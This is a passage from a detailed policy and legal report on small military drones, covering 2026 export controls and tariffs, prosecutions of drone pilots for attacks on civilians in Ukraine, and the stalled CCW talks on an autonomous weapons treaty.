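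In its August rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropped the wind test. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the bureau reasoned that the controls were ineffective and burdened American firms, because universities openly teach the technology and open-source communities share it. The rule also eased controls on military drone parts that the bureau considers less sensitive, including propellers, controllers and chargers (Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*).

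According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the August rule also extended the control list to drones flown beyond the pilot's sight whose flight time was too short for the old entry. Sellers must check that such a drone is not going to a military user in countries such as China, Venezuela and Iraq, and they cannot send it to Russia without a licence. These checks cover the buyer as well as the drone, which the controls of the 1990s did not. Like the sanctions, they depend on honest answers.

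On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most imported drones weighing up to 25 kg and 100 per cent on larger ones and those with thermal cameras. In the proclamation he objected to American manufacturers' dependence on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. That dependence is also one reason American controls on parts can do little by themselves.

### Export regimes that Russia can block

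Neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement is known to have changed its thresholds for drones since 2022. The United States changed how it applies the MTCR's rules without changing their text. At their December 2025 meeting, Wassenaar members updated entries on goods including lasers, cameras and batteries.

Russia and Ukraine belong to both arrangements, which work by consensus, so Russia can veto a control aimed at its own suppliers. According to SIPRI, Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement led a growing number of governments to adopt the blocked controls themselves. The EU did the same in September 2025, when it added to its common list the controls that several members had introduced separately, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

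The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) held no plenary in 2025 because members could not agree on a chair, and the applications of nine EU countries have been stalled for years. The European External Action Service (EEAS) does not say who was responsible.

In 2024 American and European officials discussed expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without Russian participation, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one" (WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024)). Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. A group without Russia could agree on new control lists more quickly, but its members would lose one of the few forums where Russian officials still have to discuss arms transfers.

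Russia's veto may not fully explain the outdated drone entries, since there is little sign that other members wanted stricter ones. The United States has raised its own threshold from 30 minutes to three hours. China belongs to neither arrangement and sets its own rules, though it has said since 1992 that it follows the MTCR's guidelines.

### The argument over parts

DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, argues that the MTCR's focus on payload and range misses the danger of cheap drones, which comes from how many a factory can build and how fast it can change them. This implies that officials should control what the production line needs. The campaign group Control Arms makes a legal case for such controls in its *Activity Report 2025* (2026), calling on members of the Arms Trade Treaty to regulate parts and components, as the treaty requires, and to hold dedicated discussions on them.

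The usual objection to controlling drone parts, that they are too common, is convincing for motors but weaker for thermal cameras and recognition computers. Millions of people buy small motors, batteries and circuit boards, and hardly anyone can trace a chip once it leaves its original supply chain. Fewer companies make thermal cameras and recognition computers, and these are expensive enough for sellers to record who bought them. Thermal cameras also let pilots hunt at night, and recognition computers let software choose the target. Governments could require makers of these few items to keep sales records without restricting motors or requiring hobbyists to get a licence.

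Tighter controls could also hurt Ukraine, whose workshops buy from many of the same factories as Russia's. A Chinese ban on autopilot exports to both countries might hurt Ukraine more, since Russia has a long land border and close political ties with China. Controls on Russia alone would need Beijing's cooperation.

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, who include China but not Russia or the United States, discussed parts and components in working groups in 2026.

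## Attempts to hold attackers to account, 2024 to 2026

Criminal courts need no new law to convict drone pilots who deliberately attack civilians, because such attacks are already a war crime. But enforcement has been limited. Ukraine is known to have convicted one Russian pilot, in his absence, though other verdicts may not have been reported abroad. Prosecutors have sent a case against ten more to court. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has not announced any warrants for short-range drone attacks.

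### Which courts can act

| Court | Drone attacks it can try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian courts | Any in Ukraine, by either side | Very few pilots in custody |
| ICC | Those in Ukraine, Darfur and other places under investigation | Cannot hold a trial without the accused |
| Other countries' courts | Depends on national law | Usually need the suspect on their soil or a victim of their own nationality |
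| Russian courts | Under Russian law, attacks on Russia and on land it has annexed | Little outside scrutiny |
| Sudanese courts | Any in Sudan | The warring sides control the territory and the evidence |

Russia is not a member of the ICC, but the court can try crimes on Ukrainian territory because Ukraine accepted its jurisdiction, first by declaration and since January 2025 as a member. When it joined, Ukraine excluded, for seven years, war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals. Lawyers dispute how far that exclusion holds. The exclusion makes an ICC case over the bus and ambulance attacks in Horlivka less likely. Ukraine is not publicly known to have prosecuted any Ukrainian pilot for such an attack.

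The ICC's jurisdiction in Sudan depends on a 2005 Security Council referral. For Sudan, the list of investigations on the ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* page still includes only Darfur, so the court can investigate the army's strikes on the hospital in Ed Daein, in Darfur, but not the RSF's attack on the kindergarten in Kalogi, in South Kordofan. Only the Council could extend the referral, and Russia and China would not support even a wider arms embargo. The UN Fact-Finding Mission can gather evidence but cannot try anyone. The ICC's list also includes Mali, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the State of Palestine, but not Haiti, Lebanon or Burkina Faso.

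The ICC has publicly issued warrants for six Russians. The two from 2023, for President Putin and the children's commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, concern the transfer of Ukrainian children to Russia. In March 2024 the court added two commanders for attacks on civilian objects, according to the EUAA's *War crimes committed by the Russian military in Ukraine*. In June 2024 it added the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* links the June warrants to the missile and drone campaign against the power grid, so they are the public warrants most closely connected to drone attacks. The court can issue warrants in secret, so there may be others. The United States imposed sanctions on the court in October 2026, according to Sukhov (2026) in *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin,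 prompts backlash*.

Some countries claim universal jurisdiction, the power to try war crimes wherever they took place and whoever committed them. In 2022 a German court used it to convict a former Syrian intelligence officer who had moved to Germany. No foreign court is known to have tried a drone pilot this way, and a Russian pilot who never travels to Europe faces little risk from it.

### The cases so far

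None of the accused in the table was in custody.

| Accused | Alleged attack | Charge | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepan Suminin, Russian pilot | Grenade dropped on a couple in Kherson region, May 2023 | War crime | 12 years, June 2025 |
| Ten Russian pilots | Attacks on pedestrians, cars, medics and rescuers in Kherson region, 2025 | War crime | Indictment sent to court, September 2026 |
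| Head of a Rubikon FPV crew | Three attacks on Sumy, August–September 2026, two killed | War crimes | Formal suspect, November 2026 |
| Two senior Russian officers, in separate cases | Long-range drone strikes on energy sites, 2023–24 | War crimes | Formal suspects |
| Nobody named | Killing of photojournalist Antoni Lallican, October 2025 | War crimes inquiries in France and Ukraine | Investigations opened |
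| Three Ukrainian pilots | Attacks in Russia | Killing a civilian (one), terrorism (two) | Life, June, October and November 2026 |
| Commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment | Attacks on Volgograd and Krasnodar regions | Terrorism | Life, July 2026 |
| Robert Brovdi, Ukraine's drone commander | Explosives on a road in Kursk region, March 2025 | Terrorism | Life |

Suminin's case has the most evidence on record. According to *Ukraine*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), a couple in the village of Odradokamianka hid in roadside bushes when they heard a drone. When the husband thought it had gone, he stepped out to check, and a grenade landed beside him. He survived with wounds to his leg, chest and hand. Prosecutors had the couple's testimony and fragments from his body, but the decisive evidence came from Suminin's own messages. He had sent his brother a photograph of the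 armed drone, described the attack to his brother and his commander, and forwarded an official's post about the casualty. When his brother asked whether the victims were civilians, he answered that it did not matter and that "any male person is a target". HRMMU had suspected that pilots thought this way but had not been able to confirm it.

In June 2026 the SSU, Ukraine's security service, named ten pilots of Russia's 404th Motor Rifle Regiment as suspects. The indictment followed in September. According to Pressorg24's *В суд направили дело против 10 военнослужащих рф за атаки с дронов*, it accuses them of attacking a couple on a central street, dropping an explosive on a man walking his dogs and, in one pilot's case, twice attacking rescuers. The announcements include little of the evidence and differ on the outcome of the attacks. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ten Russians identified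 over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast* (2026), the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, said that the dog walker and the rescuers had died. But prosecutors charged the ten under the part of the war-crimes article that does not cover murder and carries a maximum sentence of 12 years. They may have been unable to tie specific deaths to specific pilots.

The Sumy charges do include the part on killing. InternetUA's *СБУ заочно повідомила підозру начальнику російських дронарів, які атакували FPV-дронами цивільних* (2026) reports that the suspect led the crew and flew its drones. He is the only one of the accused from Rubikon, the centre that spreads Russian drone tactics. The two officers accused over energy sites worked differently. Ukrinform's *Russian commander notified in absentia of suspicion* describes one who allegedly ordered crews to send Geran-2 drones to coordinates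 chosen beforehand.

The French inquiry rests on Lallican's nationality, so it doesn't need universal jurisdiction. *Ukraine*, from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), calls the strike deliberate. That would be harder to prove than in Suminin's attack, because Lallican was embedded with a Ukrainian brigade and the three other civilians present were reportedly building fortifications. A court would need to know what the pilot could see, such as any press markings.

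Reports of the Russian verdicts come mostly from the state broadcaster RT, which published almost nothing about the evidence. A terrorism charge also lets a court avoid the main question in the law of war, whether the target was military. Soldiers may not be punished merely for attacking lawful targets. Some of the Ukrainian attacks may well have been crimes, but these verdicts are poor evidence either way. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, says that in most Russian trials of captured Ukrainians the only evidence is a filmed confession by a prisoner who had no independent lawyer.

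Ukraine's trials are more open when it holds the accused. BBC's *Russian soldier sentenced to life in jail in unprecedented Ukrainian trial* reported that a court in Zaporizhzhia tried the captured soldier Dmitry Kurashov in person for shooting a prisoner, with outside monitors following the hearings, and jailed him for life. Drone pilots are harder to capture because they work some distance behind the infantry. Sometimes the army attacks them before prosecutors can bring a case. After a drone killed a one-year-old boy in the village of Pravdyne on 9 July 2025, Ukraine's General Staff announced within three days that it had destroyed the crew responsible, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone unit after Kherson infant killed*. Enemy drone crews are lawful targets, so the attack required no trial, but it left nobody to question, and no court will check whether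 the army hit the right crew.

### From a video to a name

Investigators usually start from published footage, trace the victim and then identify the unit, which the channels that publish the footage often name. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine did this in Kherson. The ten pilots' regiment belongs to the "Dnepr" group of forces, which the Commission had named a year earlier.

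Investigations usually fail at the step from identifying the unit to identifying the pilot. A unit has many pilots, the footage does not show who flew the drone, and an FPV drone destroys itself. Oleksii Butenko, who heads war-crimes work at the Kherson regional prosecutor's office, told IWPR that the pilot may be 5 to 15 km from the impact and that fighting keeps investigators away from some sites. Suminin gave himself away. He even told journalists who telephoned him, pretending to represent a Russian youth organisation, that he had footage of himself hitting targets. Russia's informants may also provide leads. Ukraine sentenced a schoolteacher to life in prison for sending Russia the positions of troops in Kherson, and the SSU identified her contact as the commander of a drone unit.

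At the time of Suminin's conviction, the authorities in Kherson region had opened 3,339 proceedings over drone attacks, and one had produced a conviction. Butenko counted 194 civilians killed by drones there, and by June 2026 Kravchenko put the figure at more than 300.

### What a commander must have known

A commander who orders an attack on civilians is guilty of that attack, just like the pilot. Command responsibility is a separate rule for commanders who gave no such order. Under the Rome Statute a court must find that:

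- the pilots were under the commander's effective control;
- the commander knew of their crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes or have them punished.

Prosecutors must also prove that a subordinate committed at least one underlying crime, though they may not need to name the pilot if they can prove which unit the pilot belonged to.

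Months of repeated attacks, from which the Commission inferred a policy, also help to prove what a commander knew. A commander might not have known about one strike on a bus, but after ten months of published videos a claim of ignorance would be hard to believe and, even if true, hard to excuse. Repetition does not show, however, which officer had the power to stop the attacks, or whether any officer opened an inquiry that was never made public. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018 partly because they found that the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done about troops fighting in another country. Officers directing pilots across the Dnipro would find that defence harder to use.

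Suminin confessed in messages to his commander. If that officer did nothing, his failure to punish Suminin would be strong evidence of command responsibility, but IWPR mentions no charge against him. Ukrainian prosecutors have gone further against artillery commanders. IWPR's *Life Sentence Issued in First Verdict Over Kherson Shelling* reports that a court sentenced a lieutenant colonel to life in absentia for shelling that killed 13 people in Kherson, though the defence had argued that the evidence was insufficient. Perepechko's *5 Russian generals suspected of involvement in shelling of deoccupied Kherson region* reports that five more senior officers, four of them generals, are suspects over shelling in 2023. Artillery crews fire on orders, which gives prosecutors an order to trace, whereas a drone pilot can pick a car without asking anyone. Command responsibility therefore suits drone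 cases better. Ukraine added it to its criminal code in October 2024, together with crimes against humanity, but the known charges over short-range drones use neither provision.

### Four people and a state

A self-targeting drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. People had chosen the petrol station it was flying to and had trained its software to find propane tanks. No charges over the strike are publicly known.

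The natural charge against the person who launched the drone is intentionally attacking a civilian object. A court would have to find that this person meant the drone to attack the station and knew the facts that made it civilian. The charge would not depend on which of the station's tanks the software picked or whether the drone arrived. Someone who had loaded the route images would struggle to deny knowing the destination, but a soldier who only launched the drone might not have known it. Anyone who honestly believed that the station was fuelling army trucks would also lack the necessary knowledge.

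Nobody aimed at the people sheltering beside the wall, so a court would also have to decide whether their killing was intentional. The ICC would ask whether the accused meant to kill or knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. Deaths on a busy forecourt might meet that test, but deaths from a crash on the way there are less likely to. A Ukrainian court could convict more easily, because Ukrainian law also treats a killing as intentional if the accused foresaw it and consciously accepted it.

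The commander who chose the petrol station as a target would be judged by the same standard as the person who launched the drone, and could less easily claim ignorance. A superior who left the choice to the crew would answer for the attack under command responsibility. The case against that superior would grow stronger with each further petrol station attacked.

The developer is the hardest to convict. Putting propane tanks on a target list is not a crime in itself, because fuel at an army depot is a lawful target. To convict an accomplice, the ICC must normally find that the person acted for the purpose of helping the crime, or contributed to a group's plan knowing what the group intended. Prosecutors would need messages, briefings or test reports showing that the developer knew where the army would use the software. Training scenes modelled on city petrol stations would be strong evidence.

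Russia can be held responsible as a state without proof of intent. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation. However, it is difficult to find a court to hear a claim. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over Russian actions since September 2022. More than 30 states signed a convention in December 2025 to set up a claims commission for Ukraine, but Russia is unlikely to pay the commission's awards voluntarily.

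### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The programmer did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict who it would be, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch made a similar legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). War crimes generally require intent, so if software kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to convict.

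Defenders of existing law argue that someone always decides to launch, and that this decision is already unlawful if civilians could foreseeably trigger the weapon. They add that the state is responsible even when no individual is guilty, and that ordinary weapons also go astray without anyone committing a crime. They are mostly right, but they sometimes rely too heavily on command responsibility, which covers crimes by human subordinates. Software cannot commit a crime, so if no subordinate did either, the commander has not failed to prevent one. The commander is then responsible only for their own decisions.

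The law already covers the attack on the station at Zaporizhzhia. A court could try the people who chose to attack it, but their names are not known. A self-targeting drone makes such people harder to identify, because it has no pilot who might give himself away as Suminin did.

The Velykyi Burluk case comes closer to what Sparrow described, if the seven V2Us really did leave a military mission to attack a market. A crew that had no reason to expect this would probably not be guilty of any crime. That excuse weakens once the army learns what the drones did. If a commander who has been warned accepts the risk and keeps launching them near villages, and people die, a Ukrainian court should be able to convict. The ICC might still acquit, because the commander would have known only that a drone might attack a market, not that it would.

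## Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty, 2013 to November 2026

In the attack on the market at Velykyi Burluk, software may have picked civilians without anyone intending it. A treaty could fill the gap in the rules that this attack may have exposed. If states banned weapons whose targets the user cannot predict, launching one would itself be unlawful, and nobody would have to prove that the crew foresaw the victims. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade, but on 21 November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

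### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 convention with 128 member states. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Members adopted the newest of the five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Members decide by consensus, meaning that no member objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass, but one objection blocks any decision, even on the agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement", which gives great leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement (Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

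Defenders of the CCW answer that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all members. But states join each protocol separately, so a government that disliked a new one could stay out of it. The consensus rule also lets that government stop the other 127 members from adopting the protocol at all.

### From "discuss" to "elaborate"

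In 2013 the members asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every member and has met every year since. The table lists the main steps and takes the wording of the 2021 mandate from United Nations (2022) and that of the 2023 mandate from United Nations (2025).

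| Year | What the members agreed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" |
| 2016 | To set up the Group of Governmental Experts |
| 2019 | To endorse 11 guiding principles |
| 2021 | To "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | To formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

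The 2019 principles are not binding. They include two points that nobody had seriously disputed: international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, from a binding treaty to a political declaration like the one on armed drones in 2016. That ambiguity made the 2023 mandate acceptable to governments whether or not they wanted a treaty.

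### Appeals and votes

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, when it was clear that states would miss the deadline. On 13 November the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Türk also warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. The spread of FPV drones to the Sahel and the Congo within about three years makes his fear reasonable.

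The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained.

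The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" and still want a non-binding one. Jurist reported in November that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a narrower count of 76 states that supported moving to negotiations by early September. Of these, 70 were CCW members, a small majority of the 128. A year earlier only 42 states had joined a similar statement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

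### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report to a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report contains:

- a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system;
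- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law that applies in war;
- measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

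GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, gives a good idea of the description. It covered any weapon that works with other technology as a single system and "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. The Red Cross called the version in the July 2026 draft workable and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

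Two words in the December draft could matter a great deal for drones. The draft described a weapon that "can" identify, select "and" engage targets. Because of "can", a drone with a self-targeting mode would seem to count even when a pilot was flying it by hand. But a government could use the "and" to argue that a drone fell outside the description if a person had identified the target and the software had done only the rest.

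Delegates disagreed about the content of the report they had just adopted. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" France saw "clear prohibitions" in the report, and Spain said that it kept the two-tier approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Brazil thought that the prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba complained that the report did not properly reflect the two-tier approach.

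This is partly because the prohibitions in the final text mostly repeat existing law. Human Rights Watch describes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, but using such weapons was already unlawful. The text adds an agreement that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance. Türkiye immediately stated for the record that this created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over a weapon (United Nations).

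### What the final text left out

Human Rights Watch and several delegations listed provisions that had appeared in earlier drafts or had wide support. Most of these provisions would have been relevant to the drones in Ukraine.

| Missing from the final text | Why it matters for small drones |
|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | A crew needs to know what the software will attack beyond the front line |
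| Explainability and traceability | Investigators need records to establish who or what chose a target |
| Design and development | Developers decide which objects the software looks for |
| Legal review after modification | An update can make an ordinary drone self-targeting |
| Human authorisation of major changes to mission or target | The V2Us at Velykyi Burluk reportedly left their planned mission |
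| Ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people | The drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly attacked whatever they found |
| Ethical considerations | Some objections to machines choosing whom to kill are moral, whatever the error rate |

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reported that The Washington Post had reached a similar conclusion, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

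The American delegation said instead that the group had run out of time on questions such as when to review a modified weapon. Norway, a strong supporter of negotiations, also said that some measures had not been mature enough. But lack of time does not explain why words that had been in the draft for years disappeared in the last week. Brazil said that the words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability" had been in every earlier version.

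### Why governments disagree

**Russia** told the preparatory meeting that existing law already covers these weapons fully and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The first argument is partly right, since existing law already prohibited the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. But if each state decides what human control means, Russia could say that the crew exercised control by loading a route.

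The **United States** prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meeting days, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The proposal has some merit, because lawyers and engineers still disagree about when a software change requires a new review. It would also leave the United States free to develop its weapons while talks continued.

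**India** wanted the group to continue deliberating, without a treaty as its declared goal. It argued that the technology is changing fast, that rules should not impede or stigmatise legitimate research, and that states face different threats. It also opposed a second set of rules elsewhere. **Israel** said less, stressing that the September report left open the form of any agreement and that the CCW was the right place for further talks. Reuters listed Israel, the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that oppose binding rules (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)).

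**Supporters of a treaty** say governments have discussed the subject for long enough. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Norway said states still had to decide the limits of acceptable autonomy but could do so during the negotiations. Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand rejected any further mandate that was limited to discussion. Most supporters also accepted compromises. For example, Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

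Singapore probably made the best argument for going slowly. It shares the aim of binding rules, but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. But waiting for those states to join would let them delay the rules for as long as they like.

**Ukraine**'s position is harder to establish. It was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, lists Ukraine with the European and NATO states, separately from the seven countries that pressed for a treaty within a year. Its interests conflict, because Ukrainians died in the strike of 6 July, but the country is short of soldiers, has tested self-targeting drones in Crimea and has discussed relaxing its own ban. The worst result for Ukraine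 would be a treaty that bound it but not Russia.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in 2026 had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. In early October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of those talks.

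The conference nearly failed to start because Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and wanted any member to be able to stop them. These demands were aimed at the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting an agenda because of this dispute. Russia had used the same tactic in November 2024, when members had to hold their whole annual meeting informally (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

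Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November. Delegates spent the week talking informally. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that they never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the following days. Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which has called the CCW process dysfunctional, so the commentary is partisan, but its sequence of events matches other reports at the beginning and the end.

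| Time | Wording under discussion | What treaty supporters had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Only the seven countries' one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, but every key term was in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
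| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements | The certainty of a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

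Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. The majority had conceded so much that the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to the choice of verb. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m.

The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The members will then decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty at that point too.

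The verb may matter less than those arguing about it suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But the cybercrime mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote if it failed to agree. Neither is true of the CCW mandate. Since 2021, the members have moved from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "an instrument", which is very little progress for five years.

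The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The talks could have collapsed completely on Friday, and the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer had said that leaving with nothing would be "terrible for the world".

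### A treaty made elsewhere

Some supporters had given up on the CCW before the conference ended. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like those that led to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Rauf thinks supporters are increasingly prepared to do this, but that much depends on what the expert group produces by 2028. By early December no government was known to have launched such a process.

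The two precedents began in similar ways. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which they completed the next year. At a review conference in 2006, CCW members did not agree to open negotiations on cluster munitions, and Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty in 2008. Because only supporters took part, no opponent could block either text.

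The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either treaty. The mine ban still had a large effect. More than 160 states joined, members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade in them almost ended. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it, and Ukraine tried to get out of it too. Governments that think they may have to fight Russia would probably be just as wary of giving up self-targeting drones.

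Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines because they are harder to recognise. An inspector can identify a mine by looking at it, but the ordinary and self-targeting versions of the Molniya differ mainly in their computer and software. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore do less than a mine ban to stop secret stockpiling. It could still affect manufacturers, banks and armies that care about their reputation, and it would give prosecutors in member states a clear rule.

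One of two other routes is Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested in September that states explore it, and the 70 members that supported negotiations by then would be enough to call one. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single state might again be able to veto it at the last stage.

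The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. It took a similar route in 2013, when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it at a consensus conference. In October, 163 states, well over a majority, voted for negotiations inside the CCW, but nobody knows how many of them would support a second forum. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but has warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, and India, South Korea and Russia also oppose a second forum.

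### Would the draft have covered Kherson?

The September text would not have applied to the attacks on civilians in Kherson that the UN investigated. Pilots watched people through live cameras, chose them and struck. The drones did not identify or select anyone, so they fall outside the text's description however it is read. Last-mile guidance or flight to stored coordinates would not change this.

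Supporters of a treaty want to address the loss of human judgement, but the harm in Kherson came from the judgement of human pilots, who were already breaking some of the oldest rules in the law of war. A new treaty on autonomous weapons, however strict, would not have covered the attacks that caused almost all the short-range drone casualties in HRMMU's figures up to 2025.

### Would it have covered a drone looking for fuel tanks?

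The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia probably fits the description adopted in September. People chose the petrol station and the type of object to hit, but the software was supposed to find a particular propane tank and attack it without a pilot. Under the December draft, a weapon could fit the description even if a person had chosen its target parameters. If the September description works the same way, Russia could not argue that programming the drone to look for propane tanks made it an ordinary weapon.

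Even if the text covered the drone, it would have done little to prevent the attack. Its rules mostly restate existing law, which the crew had already broken by aiming at a civilian petrol station. The requirement of control and human judgement might add something, since nobody could call the drone off. But Russia would reply that people exercised control when they chose the destination, and Türkiye's reading would support that argument. The text no longer mentions design and development, a reference that might have covered the person who trained the software.

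Restoring the lost provisions would help less than one might expect:

- A ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would not apply, because the software was looking for tanks.
- A ban on unpredictable weapons might not apply either, since the crew knew roughly what the drone would attack.
- Traceability would have helped investigators, who depended on finding unencrypted computers in drones that failed to explode.

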